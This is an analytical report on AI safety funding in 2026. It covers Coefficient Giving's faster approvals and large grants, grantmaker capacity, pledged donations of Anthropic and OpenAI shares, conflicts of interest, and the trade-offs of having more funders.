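In 2024 Moskovitz said he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to let its staff choose which areas were worth the trouble. Within the areas he and Tuna fund, the staff now have more freedom. Coefficient Giving announced in September 2026 that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

### How the number of approvals fell

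In the process that Toner described in 2016, an investigator needed senior approval twice, once before telling a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy was strongly interested and again before recommending the grant. Sometimes another colleague had to challenge the case for the grant rigorously, but the grant didn't need that person's agreement. Toner hoped that senior staff would eventually trust investigators enough to check only a claim or two, which is roughly how the 2026 rule works.

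Open Philanthropy gave a reason for this on its page for prospective donors. The person who approves a grant usually knows much less than the program officer, who knows much less than the organisation asking for money. Funders also have no quick way to measure whether a decision was good. These are reasons to let the best-informed person decide, but they also mean that an investigator with poor judgement could make bad grants for years before anyone noticed.

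Coefficient's technical AI safety team was the first to try a faster approval process, for a 2025 call for proposals. The team made more than 200 grants that year. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that other teams were considering a similar process. He wanted shorter investigations and approvals, especially for lower-risk grants. In spring 2026, staff members George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up grantmaking on AI and biosecurity.

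Coefficient hasn't defined a "typical" grant. Its largest awards probably need approval from more than two people, since it has long investigated bigger and riskier grants more thoroughly.

### Four large grants

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after the first conversation. The institute had no past work to assess, so the investigators could judge little besides Tsimerman and the plan, which partly explains the speed.

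Resolution's $160 million grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. OpenAI's nonprofit received less than $160 million in donations from its founding through 2021. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Resolution had started in June, a month before it announced the grant. $108 million of the grant is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and Coefficient is currently its only funder.

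Resolution's founders include researchers from the team at the UK government's AISI that ran the Alignment Project, where they chose grants with public money. Resolution depends entirely on Coefficient for funding, including the small regranting budget from which they will still choose some grants.

The two other grants went to organisations Coefficient knew well. Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Epoch's grant is more than double the total Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so its average yearly funding from Coefficient will be at least 2.7 times as high.

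These four decisions come to about $308 million, almost a third of what Coefficient planned to commit to AI safety in 2026.

### Money per grantmaker

Coefficient has 217 staff, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Of the 119 who work on grants, 43 are on teams that focus on AI. The bulletin's estimate of 75 also includes a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff. The table shows expected 2026 grants per person. For the whole field, it uses the bulletin's $1.85 billion and the rough March 2026 estimate of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers worldwide.

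| People counted | Number | Grants in 2026 | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI teams | 43 | $1 billion | $23 million |
| Coefficient's AI teams and a share of support staff | 75 | $1 billion | $13 million |
| All full-time AI safety grantmakers, high estimate | 60 | $1.85 billion | $31 million |
| All full-time AI safety grantmakers, low estimate | 30 | $1.85 billion | $62 million |

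Coefficient's 43 people probably don't all investigate grants full time, since the teams include managers and strategists. If they did, they would make up most of the world's AI safety grantmakers, according to the March estimate, a low-confidence figure that its author put together in 20 minutes. If 25 of them investigate full time, each directs about $40 million a year on average.

Coefficient's own figures for how much money each grantmaker handles also vary, and both come from attempts to attract applicants. Its spring 2026 hiring notice said each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, including those working on biosecurity as well as AI. In May, Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly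 more than $100 million.

A grantmaker who directs $23 million a year and works 1,800 hours has one hour for every $13,000. The technical team's grants averaged less than $800,000 in 2025, so a grantmaker would have to finish about 30 grants of that size a year, or one every 12 days, to direct $23 million. One grant like Epoch's covers the same amount of money for three grantmakers.

Staff who are short of time have a reason to favour large grants to organisations they already know. Coefficient recognises this trade-off. Berger wrote that helping to create a new organisation takes far more work per dollar at first but can bring greater benefits later.

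Coefficient no longer approves some of its smallest grants itself. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November, averaging about $7,200. It would be hard to justify spending a Coefficient investigator's time on grants of that size. BlueDot now judges the individual applicants, though it still relies on Coefficient's money to do so.

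### Influence beyond the decision

The number of people who approve a grant matters less if someone at Coefficient has already shaped the proposal. Muehlhauser describes how staff identify a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help the founder start quickly. He wrote that Coefficient thought somebody should start dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, he was already recruiting staff to look for founders, which takes much more time than answering applications.

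Coefficient opened the search to the public in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, which publishes a list of organisations it wants to fund. New organisations can get between $200,000 and more than $200 million, depending on how far along they are. Coefficient particularly hopes staff at leading AI companies will leave to start projects.

Grantmakers also encourage existing grantees to bring them bigger plans. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated that a third of the job was work unrelated to particular grants: advising organisations about strategy, suggesting people they could hire, introducing researchers to one another and writing memos that influenced how colleagues thought about whole areas. The same person said that a poorly worded email from a grantmaker can have more influence than its writer intends.

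The staff also advise other donors, which extends their influence. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety. In May 2026 Muehlhauser put the number in the dozens and wrote that some of them could give billions.

Grantmakers who help to start organisations can support founders who have good ideas but know nothing about payroll, and a grantmaker who sees every proposal in a field can notice when five groups are doing the same work. But a grantmaker who thought of an organisation, chose its founder and helped to set its budget will find it hard to be neutral when the grant comes up for renewal. If the idea was wrong, that grantmaker may have repeated the mistake at every stage.

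Berger warned of a related trap, where funders think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. He contrasted this with funding any proposal that does enough good per dollar, which lets grantees use more of their own knowledge. Coefficient's open call for AI governance proposals is now closed, so more of the ideas in that area have to come from its own staff.

### Is there really a shortage of grantmakers?

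Coefficient says it is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donations that organisations can use well only if they have had time to hire and plan. Muehlhauser added that when a hiring round ends with one grantmaker fewer than planned, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year.

In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, one of SFF's recommenders found this hard to believe and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and MATS. SFF's part-time recommenders direct millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

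Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It may be holding out for other funders, it may fall below Coefficient's standard for additional funding, its needs may have grown since the last grant, or it may be waiting for Coefficient's staff to assess it. More grantmakers would help with only the last two, so the shortage of grantmakers, though real, explains only some of the funding gaps that outsiders notice.

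He also said he knew things about some SFF grantees that made him doubt them. One reader suggested that Coefficient share this information with SFF. That might prevent some bad grants, but SFF's recommenders would then be more likely to reject whatever Coefficient rejects.

Hiring more grantmakers might bring in different views, depending on whom Coefficient hires. Muehlhauser wrote that four of his team's hires joined straight out of university or around graduate school, and that all four directed large sums within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all four went to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient extended the deadline for its spring hiring round because too few people had applied. It also competes for staff with AI companies where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year.

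### Faster decisions and more mistakes

Whether one approval is enough depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. As an invented example, suppose a team has 12,000 hours a year, each proposal takes 45 hours to investigate, and each approver spends another five hours on it. Four in five proposals are good. Every approver accepts all the good proposals and catches half of the bad ones that reach them.

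| Approvers | Proposals assessed | Good grants made | Bad grants made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 200 | 160 | 5 |
| One | 240 | 192 | 24 |

With one approver, the team makes 32 more good grants and 19 more bad ones. If a bad grant only wastes money that would otherwise have gone unspent, this is clearly an improvement. If a bad grant does as much harm as a good grant does good, the net gain is worth 13 good grants. The gain disappears if a bad grant does about 1.7 times that much harm.

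The example probably overstates how many mistakes the extra approvals would catch, because the three approvers would all read the same write-up and often miss the same problem. It also leaves out the harm to applicants who run out of money or take other jobs while they wait.

Some AI safety grants could do a lot of harm, for instance by speeding up a company's progress or by making a cause look partisan. Critics of the 2017 OpenAI grant think it sped up OpenAI's progress. It is therefore sensible for Coefficient to focus on cutting steps for lower-risk grants and those clearly above its standard. But someone must first judge that a grant is low-risk, and the person who knows most about it is the investigator who wants to make it.

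Outsiders can't easily provide a further check. In 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also generally stopped publishing investigators' personal ties to grantees that August and removed most of its earlier disclosures. Investigators still report these ties to whoever approves the grant, but under the new rule that could be a single colleague. Coefficient is stricter about its own financial interests. By default, it donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it won't profit from the policies its grantees recommend.

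Berger wrote in 2025 that Coefficient's grantmakers predict the main outcomes of the grants they approve and track the results. This gives Coefficient a way to learn from mistakes. Publishing even the overall accuracy of these predictions would help outsiders judge whether fewer approvals have led to worse grants.

### The mistake that more approvals would have missed

The largest error Coefficient has admitted in its recent AI grantmaking was giving too little. Berger wrote in March 2025 that the organisation had been too slow to spend on technical safety research in 2024, when by his estimate it spent roughly $50 million, and should have expanded earlier.

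He blamed Open Philanthropy's trouble hiring and its slowness to change its mind. Ajeya Cotra, who had run the technical grantmaking, moved to other work in 2024. Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outsider with long experience in technical safety, found nobody, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late that year. The results of earlier technical grants had also disappointed its leaders, and they were slow to see that better models had made such research more useful.

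Technical grants more than tripled in 2025. Some of the projects became possible only with newer models, so not all of the extra money could have gone out a year sooner. If half of it could have, the field went without roughly $55 million in 2024, nearly as much as the FTX Future Fund would have given to AI safety in a full year at its 2022 pace. This is a guess, but it suggests that a vacant job and an outdated opinion at the largest funder can cost the field about as much as losing a major donor.

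The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with about one staff member, covered some of the gap. It has made more than 150 grants since September 2023.

More approvals wouldn't have helped, because approvers see only the grants that investigators bring them. Another of Berger's examples was protecting AI companies' models from theft. Open Philanthropy recognised early on that this mattered, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it.

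## Donations from AI company shares

Coefficient Giving has been trying to make grants faster, partly because it expects many new donors, most of them with money from shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its co-founders, its staff and the company itself have promised stock worth about $250 billion to good causes, more than 100 times what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Very little of this money has a named recipient, and almost none is committed to AI safety.

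### Who has promised what

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the listing price of $83, the pledged shares are worth about $112 billion (0.8 × 1.69 billion × $83). They were worth about $79 billion at the last private price before the listing, and about $38 billion at the price of Anthropic's February fundraising.

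Anthropic's founders are not obliged to fulfil their pledges to donate. In its stock market filing, the company called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and the terms of the listing stop them from selling most of their shares for up to a year.

Anthropic has moved 846.8 million shares, 5% of its stock, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as Canelakes reports, the first increase could come at $124.50 a share. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this structure would let it switch between different forms of giving. AFP's *From Carnegie to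 Claude* (2026) points out that a nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Anthropic's fund has neither duty, and the company hasn't said when it will start giving money away.

About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme for donating their shares. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and pledges from newer employees one to one. By one estimate, which values the shares at $95 each, staff have pledged about $23 billion and the company will owe another $53 billion in matching shares. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), so the average participant has pledged about $9 million before the match, though early employees surely hold far more than recent hires. Most staff can't sell or give away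 the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, which in October was still preparing to go public. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, the figure OpenAI gave a year earlier. At the $850 billion valuation OpenAI has reached since, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

The table values Anthropic's shares at the listing price.

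| Source | Value | Status in November 2026 | Committed to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders | $112 billion | Non-binding pledge, shares mostly locked for up to a year | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Shares transferred, no timetable for giving | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic staff | $20 billion | Pledged, mostly locked until spring 2027 | No public figures |
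| Anthropic's match for staff | $46 billion | Promised on top of staff pledges | No public figures |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130–220 billion | Owned, OpenAI not yet listed | More than $130 million in preparation, partly for other causes |

The gifts that Anthropic has announced separately are mostly for causes other than AI safety. It has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million, 9% of the total, to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This gift is the closest of the four to AI safety, but it is political spending rather than charity. At least one co-founder was also planning to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children.

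Anthropic's fund may not do much for independent safety research either. The company says its safety research belongs inside the company because it has commercial as well as public value. Anthropic's main example of what the fund could do is help workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, said he was hopeful but found the plans hard to discuss because they were so abstract.

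The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million in planned AI resilience grants equals 0.1% of the lower valuation of its stake in OpenAI. The foundation has promised to give away $1 billion across all causes by the end of 2026.

Staff donations are probably AI safety groups' best hope for funding from AI company shares. Many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and each of them can decide independently where to give. But nobody has published what these employees intend to fund.

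### The forecast of $40 billion a year

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI fortunes would add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy. Many charities and funders have since repeated this range, including the Center for Global Development, a think tank, on its blog.

Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger thinks the lower figure is reasonable as an order of magnitude. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation from July 2026, he made a rough estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected to Anthropic would have about $400 billion and might spend 10% of it a year, or $40 billion. He warned that the real total could be far from this, because it depends on the value of two volatile companies and how fast their shareholders give.

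Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, objected to the 10% figure. He told Berger that even wealthy people usually give away 1% to 1.5% of what they own each year, and that earlier waves of new wealth had not changed that rate much. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* reports that Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly made the same point, using a rate of 1.2%, to question a $50 billion forecast.

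Those rates cover everything a rich person owns, including the part they mean to keep. The owners of the $400 billion have at least said they will give it away, so 1.2% is probably too low. The founders could still give at a rate that low, though, because the shares they have pledged remain their personal wealth until they transfer them.

The next table applies several giving rates to the $400 billion. The last column assumes 5% of the donations go to AI safety, which is a guess.

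| Share given away each year | Who gives at about this rate | Total per year | For AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Very rich people | $4.8 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 5% | Private foundations, which must by law | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | Berger's assumption | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | Donor-advised funds, on average | $80 billion | $4 billion |

AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The new donors would add an eighth to that total at the lowest rate and more than double it at Berger's rate.

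A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets the tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants from it later, with no deadline. Reich called these accounts "a scandal" and said wealth advisers were marketing them to Anthropic's staff. Berger replied that they pay out around 20% a year on average. But that average combines people who empty their accounts within a few years with people who leave the money there for life. Reich expects busy young employees to be tempted to put off recommending grants.

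Berger's own account of the money makes 10% look demanding. He said that about half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which he suspects will eventually fall under the 5% rule. If the foundation then gave only the minimum, $10 billion a year, the individual donors would have to give away 15% of their half each year to bring the total to $40 billion.

Reich also said the forecast could be too low. If Anthropic's staff believe what their chief executive says about how soon AI will transform the world, they should want to spend most of their money before that happens.

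Some funders are already spending based on these forecasts. On 30 November Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates health programmes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explained that they were giving sooner because they expected a lot more money in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from others. Coefficient had already written in March that it was preparing for "even larger growth in 2027 and 2028". If there are few new donors, or they give late, Coefficient will have less money left to make up the difference.

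### More donors, one kind of asset

One couple supplies about half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so a few hundred new donors would be a big improvement. If 50 of Anthropic's roughly 2,650 pledging employees each gave $5 million a year to the field, they would together give more than Longview, the largest donor adviser after Coefficient. A group that lost Coefficient's support could then seek money from other donors. Individuals can also give to election campaigns and lobbying groups, whereas American law bars private foundations like Good Ventures from funding the former and severely limits their support for the latter.

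The new donors may also decide fairly independently where to give. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations like Coefficient, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will make its own choices. Reich thinks more donors should take such advice. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, finish within their lifetimes and avoid having a large staff, but they can usually do only two of the three. Giving through an organisation like Coefficient could meet all three aims, but the same grantmakers would still choose the recipients.

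Stan raised a different problem in September. If the people who fund independent scrutiny of AI companies get their money from AI shares, that scrutiny becomes "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so the amount of it depends on what the companies are worth. The companies' critics would have the most money when the companies were doing best, and a fall in share prices would reduce many donors' wealth at once.

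How much funding the field would lose if AI shares fell depends on each donor's exposure, meaning the share of their wealth that rises and falls with AI companies. The table is based on the funders' expected AI safety giving for 2026, from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and on a scenario in which AI shares fall by 50% and donors cut their giving in proportion to their lost wealth.

The exposure figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's is 100% because nearly all its assets are OpenAI stock. Coefficient's is 50% because Moskovitz's fortune started with Facebook, now Meta, which builds its own AI models. SFF and Lightcone Commons get much of their money from Moskovitz and from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, but its donors probably own some technology shares.

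| Funder | Expected 2026 giving ($m) | Assumed exposure | Loss after a 50% fall ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 50% | 250 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 100% | 125 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 50% | 50 |
| SFF and Lightcone Commons | 109 | 50% | 27 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 10% | 5 |
| All others | 193 | 30% | 29 |
| Total | 1,852 | | 486 |

The field would lose 26% of its funding. This estimate depends most on the guess about Coefficient's exposure. The loss would be 18% if that exposure were 20%, and 34% if it were 80%. Donors might also cut their giving more slowly than their wealth falls, although Open Philanthropy paused new commitments in 2022, when its capital had shrunk.

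The FTX collapse cost the field a similar share of its funding, but SFF doubled its giving the next year. If AI shares fell, though, every large funder except perhaps Astralis would cut back at the same time.

If 100 Anthropic shareholders with all their wealth in Anthropic stock also each gave $20 million a year to AI safety, the field's funding would rise to $3.85 billion. By the Herfindahl index, funding would be as spread out as if it came from 13 equal funders, up from 3. But the same 50% fall would now remove $1.49 billion, or 39% of the total. The index counts each shareholder as a separate source, even though their donations all depend on the same stock.

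Even so, the field would be better off with the shareholders than without them. After the fall it would still have $2.37 billion a year, more than the amount expected for 2026 and $1 billion more than it would have had after the same fall without their donations. But organisations that had hired staff and signed leases on the assumption that the field would have $3.85 billion a year would have to let people go, as happened on a smaller scale to groups that had counted on FTX.

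AI shares also have an advantage as a source of money for AI safety. If AI advances much faster than investors expect, the shares should rise at about the time the work becomes most urgent. If they fall because progress has stalled, there is probably less need for the money. But the shares could also fall without any drop in the need for safety work. Anthropic's shares could halve because a rival overtook it, interest rates rose, or an AI disaster frightened investors, and a disaster would make the work more urgent.

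Donors can do a lot to protect their giving from a fall in AI shares. An American who gives shares to charity pays no tax on the gain, and the charity can sell them immediately and buy other assets. So a donor-advised fund, despite Reich's criticisms, can turn Anthropic stock into a reserve that a crash in AI shares would barely affect. Donors whose shares are still locked can't do this, and many others may not want to sell. Anthropic's own fund seems designed to keep its shares, since its stake grows as the company does.

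The value of donated shares can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later. Over that time, the three Anthropic pools other than the founders' pledge fell in value from about $160 billion to about $144 billion. The $16 billion drop is more than eight times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

### Conflicts of interest

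A donor who plans to give away every share still has a reason to want the price to stay high. If an evaluator found a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models and the share price fell by 1%, Anthropic's charitable pools would lose about $2.5 billion, more than the whole AI safety field expects to receive in 2026. A donor who cares only about malaria or animal welfare would therefore have a reason to dislike the finding.

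The largest prospective donors also have a say in running the companies. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board. Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and Sataua reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how those votes are cast. A separate trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, which limits the founders' power. Still, a group funded by a founder may have to criticise a company that its donor helps run.

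Some critics expect donations from AI company shares to steer the field even if nobody interferes with individual grants. They think Anthropic's people will fund technical research, which the company values and can use, and give nothing to groups campaigning to slow down or stop AI development. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action shows that it funds some advocacy, at least for the kind of rules it supports. Anthropic has ruled out using the benefit fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so campaigners would have to seek money from the founders and staff.

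Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and Moskovitz, the three older donors behind AI safety philanthropy, also invested early in Anthropic, a company that the field studies. AsiaOne reports that a spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares, how much they're worth or whether the nonprofit has sold any.

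This funding can expose evaluators to accusations of bias. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, relies on a funder whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. That connection isn't evidence that money influenced the findings, but someone at OpenAI who disliked them could claim that it did, and Redwood could do little to disprove the claim.

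The simplest funding rule an evaluator can adopt is to refuse payment from the companies it tests, but this offers less protection when much of the money belongs to those companies' employees. For example, an evaluator that tests Anthropic might have a budget of $10 million and take nothing from AI companies. It might get $4 million from a foundation, $3 million from a pooled fund to which Anthropic's staff contributed half, and $3 million through donor-advised funds, whose donors can stay anonymous. Between $1.5 million and $4.5 million could then come from Anthropic's staff without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the evaluator would need to ask its funders where their money came from and turn some of it down.

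Astralis has a stricter rule: it refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. An evaluator that relied on Astralis's grants would also be mostly protected from those donors' influence. But Astralis expects to give only about $100 million in 2026, and if other funders adopted the same rule, they would have to turn away most of the new money.

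Coefficient Giving takes another approach with the stakes it buys in companies whose AI safety or biosecurity work it wants to support. In October 2026, it announced that by default it would donate these shares to the Against Malaria Foundation as soon as it received them. According to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, so donating the shares is a real sacrifice if any of them do well. The foundation is also a sensible choice of recipient, since a charity that pays for bed nets has no say in AI policy.

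However, the policy applies only to future shares from Coefficient's own investments. It doesn't cover the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved in 2025 or the technology shares behind the rest of their fortune. It also doesn't apply to the other donors Coefficient advises, some of whom could well be AI company employees by next spring. Nor does it address personal ties, such as Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei.

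The arrangement also leaves Coefficient with a small indirect interest in the value of the donated stakes. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and made its largest grant ever to it in August 2026. If one of the stakes proved to be worth $200 million, the charity would need less from Coefficient, which could spend the money elsewhere. That is small next to the $4.5 billion Coefficient has promised to GiveWell's recommendations up to 2028, and it probably wouldn't sway anyone's view of AI regulation. Coefficient also says it may change the recipient.

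## What the cases have in common and whether more funders would help

If Anthropic's founders and staff do give to AI safety, they can give through existing funders or set up new ones. The field's record gives some idea of which would do more good. In nearly every case below, a few people made the decision, but the cases differ a lot in how easily someone else could have taken over.

| Case | Who paid | Who decided | How it turned out | Who could step in |
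|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, since 2019 | Mainly Tallinn, with Moskovitz from 2026 | About a dozen recommenders, whom the funders weight | Varied grants, nearly all from one fortune until 2026 | Few donors of that size |
| OpenAI grant, 2017 | Good Ventures | A few people at Open Philanthropy | A board seat with disputed effects | Investors for the money, nobody for the seat |
| Early grant to the students who later started MATS | Good Ventures | Open Philanthropy's staff | A large training programme | One or two small funders |
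| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Bankman-Fried and three colleagues | Five staff, with over 100 regrantors | Fast grants, then bankruptcy | Open Philanthropy and SFF, in part |
| Withdrawal from some areas, 2024 | Good Ventures | Moskovitz and Tuna | Some groups lost their main funder | Individual donors, for groups with a public audience |
| Technical research, 2024 | Good Ventures | Open Philanthropy's staff | Too little spending for about a year | One small fund |
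| AI company shares, from 2026 | Anthropic's founders and staff, the OpenAI Foundation | Mostly unsettled | Too early to judge | Funders whose own wealth may fall at the same time |

### A bankruptcy, a change of mind and a mistake

Only FTX ran out of money, and some of its grantees lost payments they had already received as well as future ones. In one way FTX's grantees were easier to help than others who lose a funder, because everybody knew what had happened and the donor's fraud was no reason to think worse of their work.

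When Good Ventures left some areas in 2024, its money went to other work in the field, and grantees kept what they had already received. But other funders may see a deliberate withdrawal as a judgment on the work, whereas they wouldn't see a bankruptcy that way.

A grantmaker's mistake can take years to come to light. Nobody was notified in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was spending too little on technical research, and most of the researchers who would have received the money probably never knew they had missed it. The shortfall was roughly $55 million, though that figure is a guess, and it may have exceeded the Future Fund's total awards to AI safety.

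Having more donors protects grantees if one donor goes bankrupt or changes their mind, but it helps with a grantmaker's mistake only if some of the donors don't follow that grantmaker's advice.

### The case for two Coefficient Givings

Jack Lewars, the adviser to major donors, said in 2026 that he would rather have two Coefficient Givings of the present size than one twice as large. He compares the present situation to a monopsony, a market in which many sellers have to accept the terms of a single buyer.

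Lewars's main worry is dependence. A single program officer, deciding under a lot of uncertainty, can determine whether an organisation survives. This affects grantees even when the officer does nothing. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan.

He also argues that several clever people in separate organisations will correct one another's blind spots better than the same people in one office would. The slow start on technical research supports this argument. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was too small to fill more than a little of the gap, but a second funder with 20 investigators might have filled most of it.

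Another concern is that Coefficient is a single point of failure. Lewars doesn't suggest that it has done anything wrong, but he is uncomfortable that so many organisations rely on its assets, its judgement and its staying free of scandal. FTX's collapse did a great deal of damage, although FTX had provided a much smaller share of the funding.

Lewars also doubts that one organisation can be good at every size of grant. A $100,000 grant to two founders needs a quick decision and a tolerance for failure, while a $100 million grant needs months of checks. An earlier edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 226 grants from Coefficient in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, and 234 from Manifund, averaging about $26,000. Handing Coefficient's smallest grants to BlueDot matches the grantmaker better to the size of the grant, but it doesn't reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient.

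His last point is that a dominant funder shapes the field it pays for. Its staff decide which causes and organisations deserve a serious look, and smaller funders tend to follow.

Dependence and blind spots seem to be the strongest of these reasons. The single point of failure is harder to fix, because another funder of Coefficient's size would need a comparable fortune behind it. Lewars thinks only the OpenAI Foundation and the people behind Anthropic could match Good Ventures, and their wealth is mostly AI stock. A funder relying on that wealth would judge independently, but it could run short of money at the same time as other funders.

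Lewars also doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so he expects more new money than Coefficient can spend. Coefficient's AI giving is on course to more than double in 2026, though staff time still limits it.

Lewars would like donors to build up the funds that now give tens of millions of dollars a year. He doesn't want Coefficient to shrink, and he doesn't think every donor should start a foundation. He cites Warren Buffett as a warning. In 2006 Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own, and people praised him for putting results before ego. He has since cut the foundation out of his legacy and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts, though Lewars doesn't claim that concentration was the reason. Lewars admits he has an interest here, since he sells advice to donors and runs a small fund.

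### What a second large funder would cost

Coefficient probably already employs a large share of the world's full-time AI safety grantmakers, so a rival of the same size couldn't hire enough experienced people without taking most of the other funders' staff. If 20 people moved there from Coefficient, the field would have no more investigators, and it would have to pay for a second set of lawyers, managers and systems. Applicants rejected by one organisation could apply to the other, though.

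Lewars accepts that a new funder could set off competition for staff, that its grants would probably be worse than Coefficient's at first, and that hiring from the same small circle would add little variety. But he argues that plenty of capable people work outside effective altruism, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. This is a good answer for global health but a weaker one for AI safety, because few of these people can judge a proposal in alignment theory.

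Having more funders also requires more coordination. Two funders may duplicate each other's funding for a project. More often, perhaps, each waits for the other to fund it, which Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calls "funder chicken". A reader of that post recalled SFF recommenders saying they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient to fund it.

The same reader suggested a fix. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gave it $500,000, $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder. SFF's Speculation Grants already work roughly like this within SFF. The small funder would no longer lose by funding a project early, and could use the money again. But it would get its money back only when Coefficient agreed with it, so it would have a reason to pick projects it expected Coefficient to fund.

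### More funders and harmful projects

More funders also give a harmful project more chances to find a backer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everybody. Even if all members want the best for the world and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, the group acts too often, because the most optimistic member can go ahead without the others.

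If n funders judge a harmful project independently, and each would wrongly back it with probability p, the probability that at least one funds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, that is 5% for one funder, 19% for four and 54% for fifteen.

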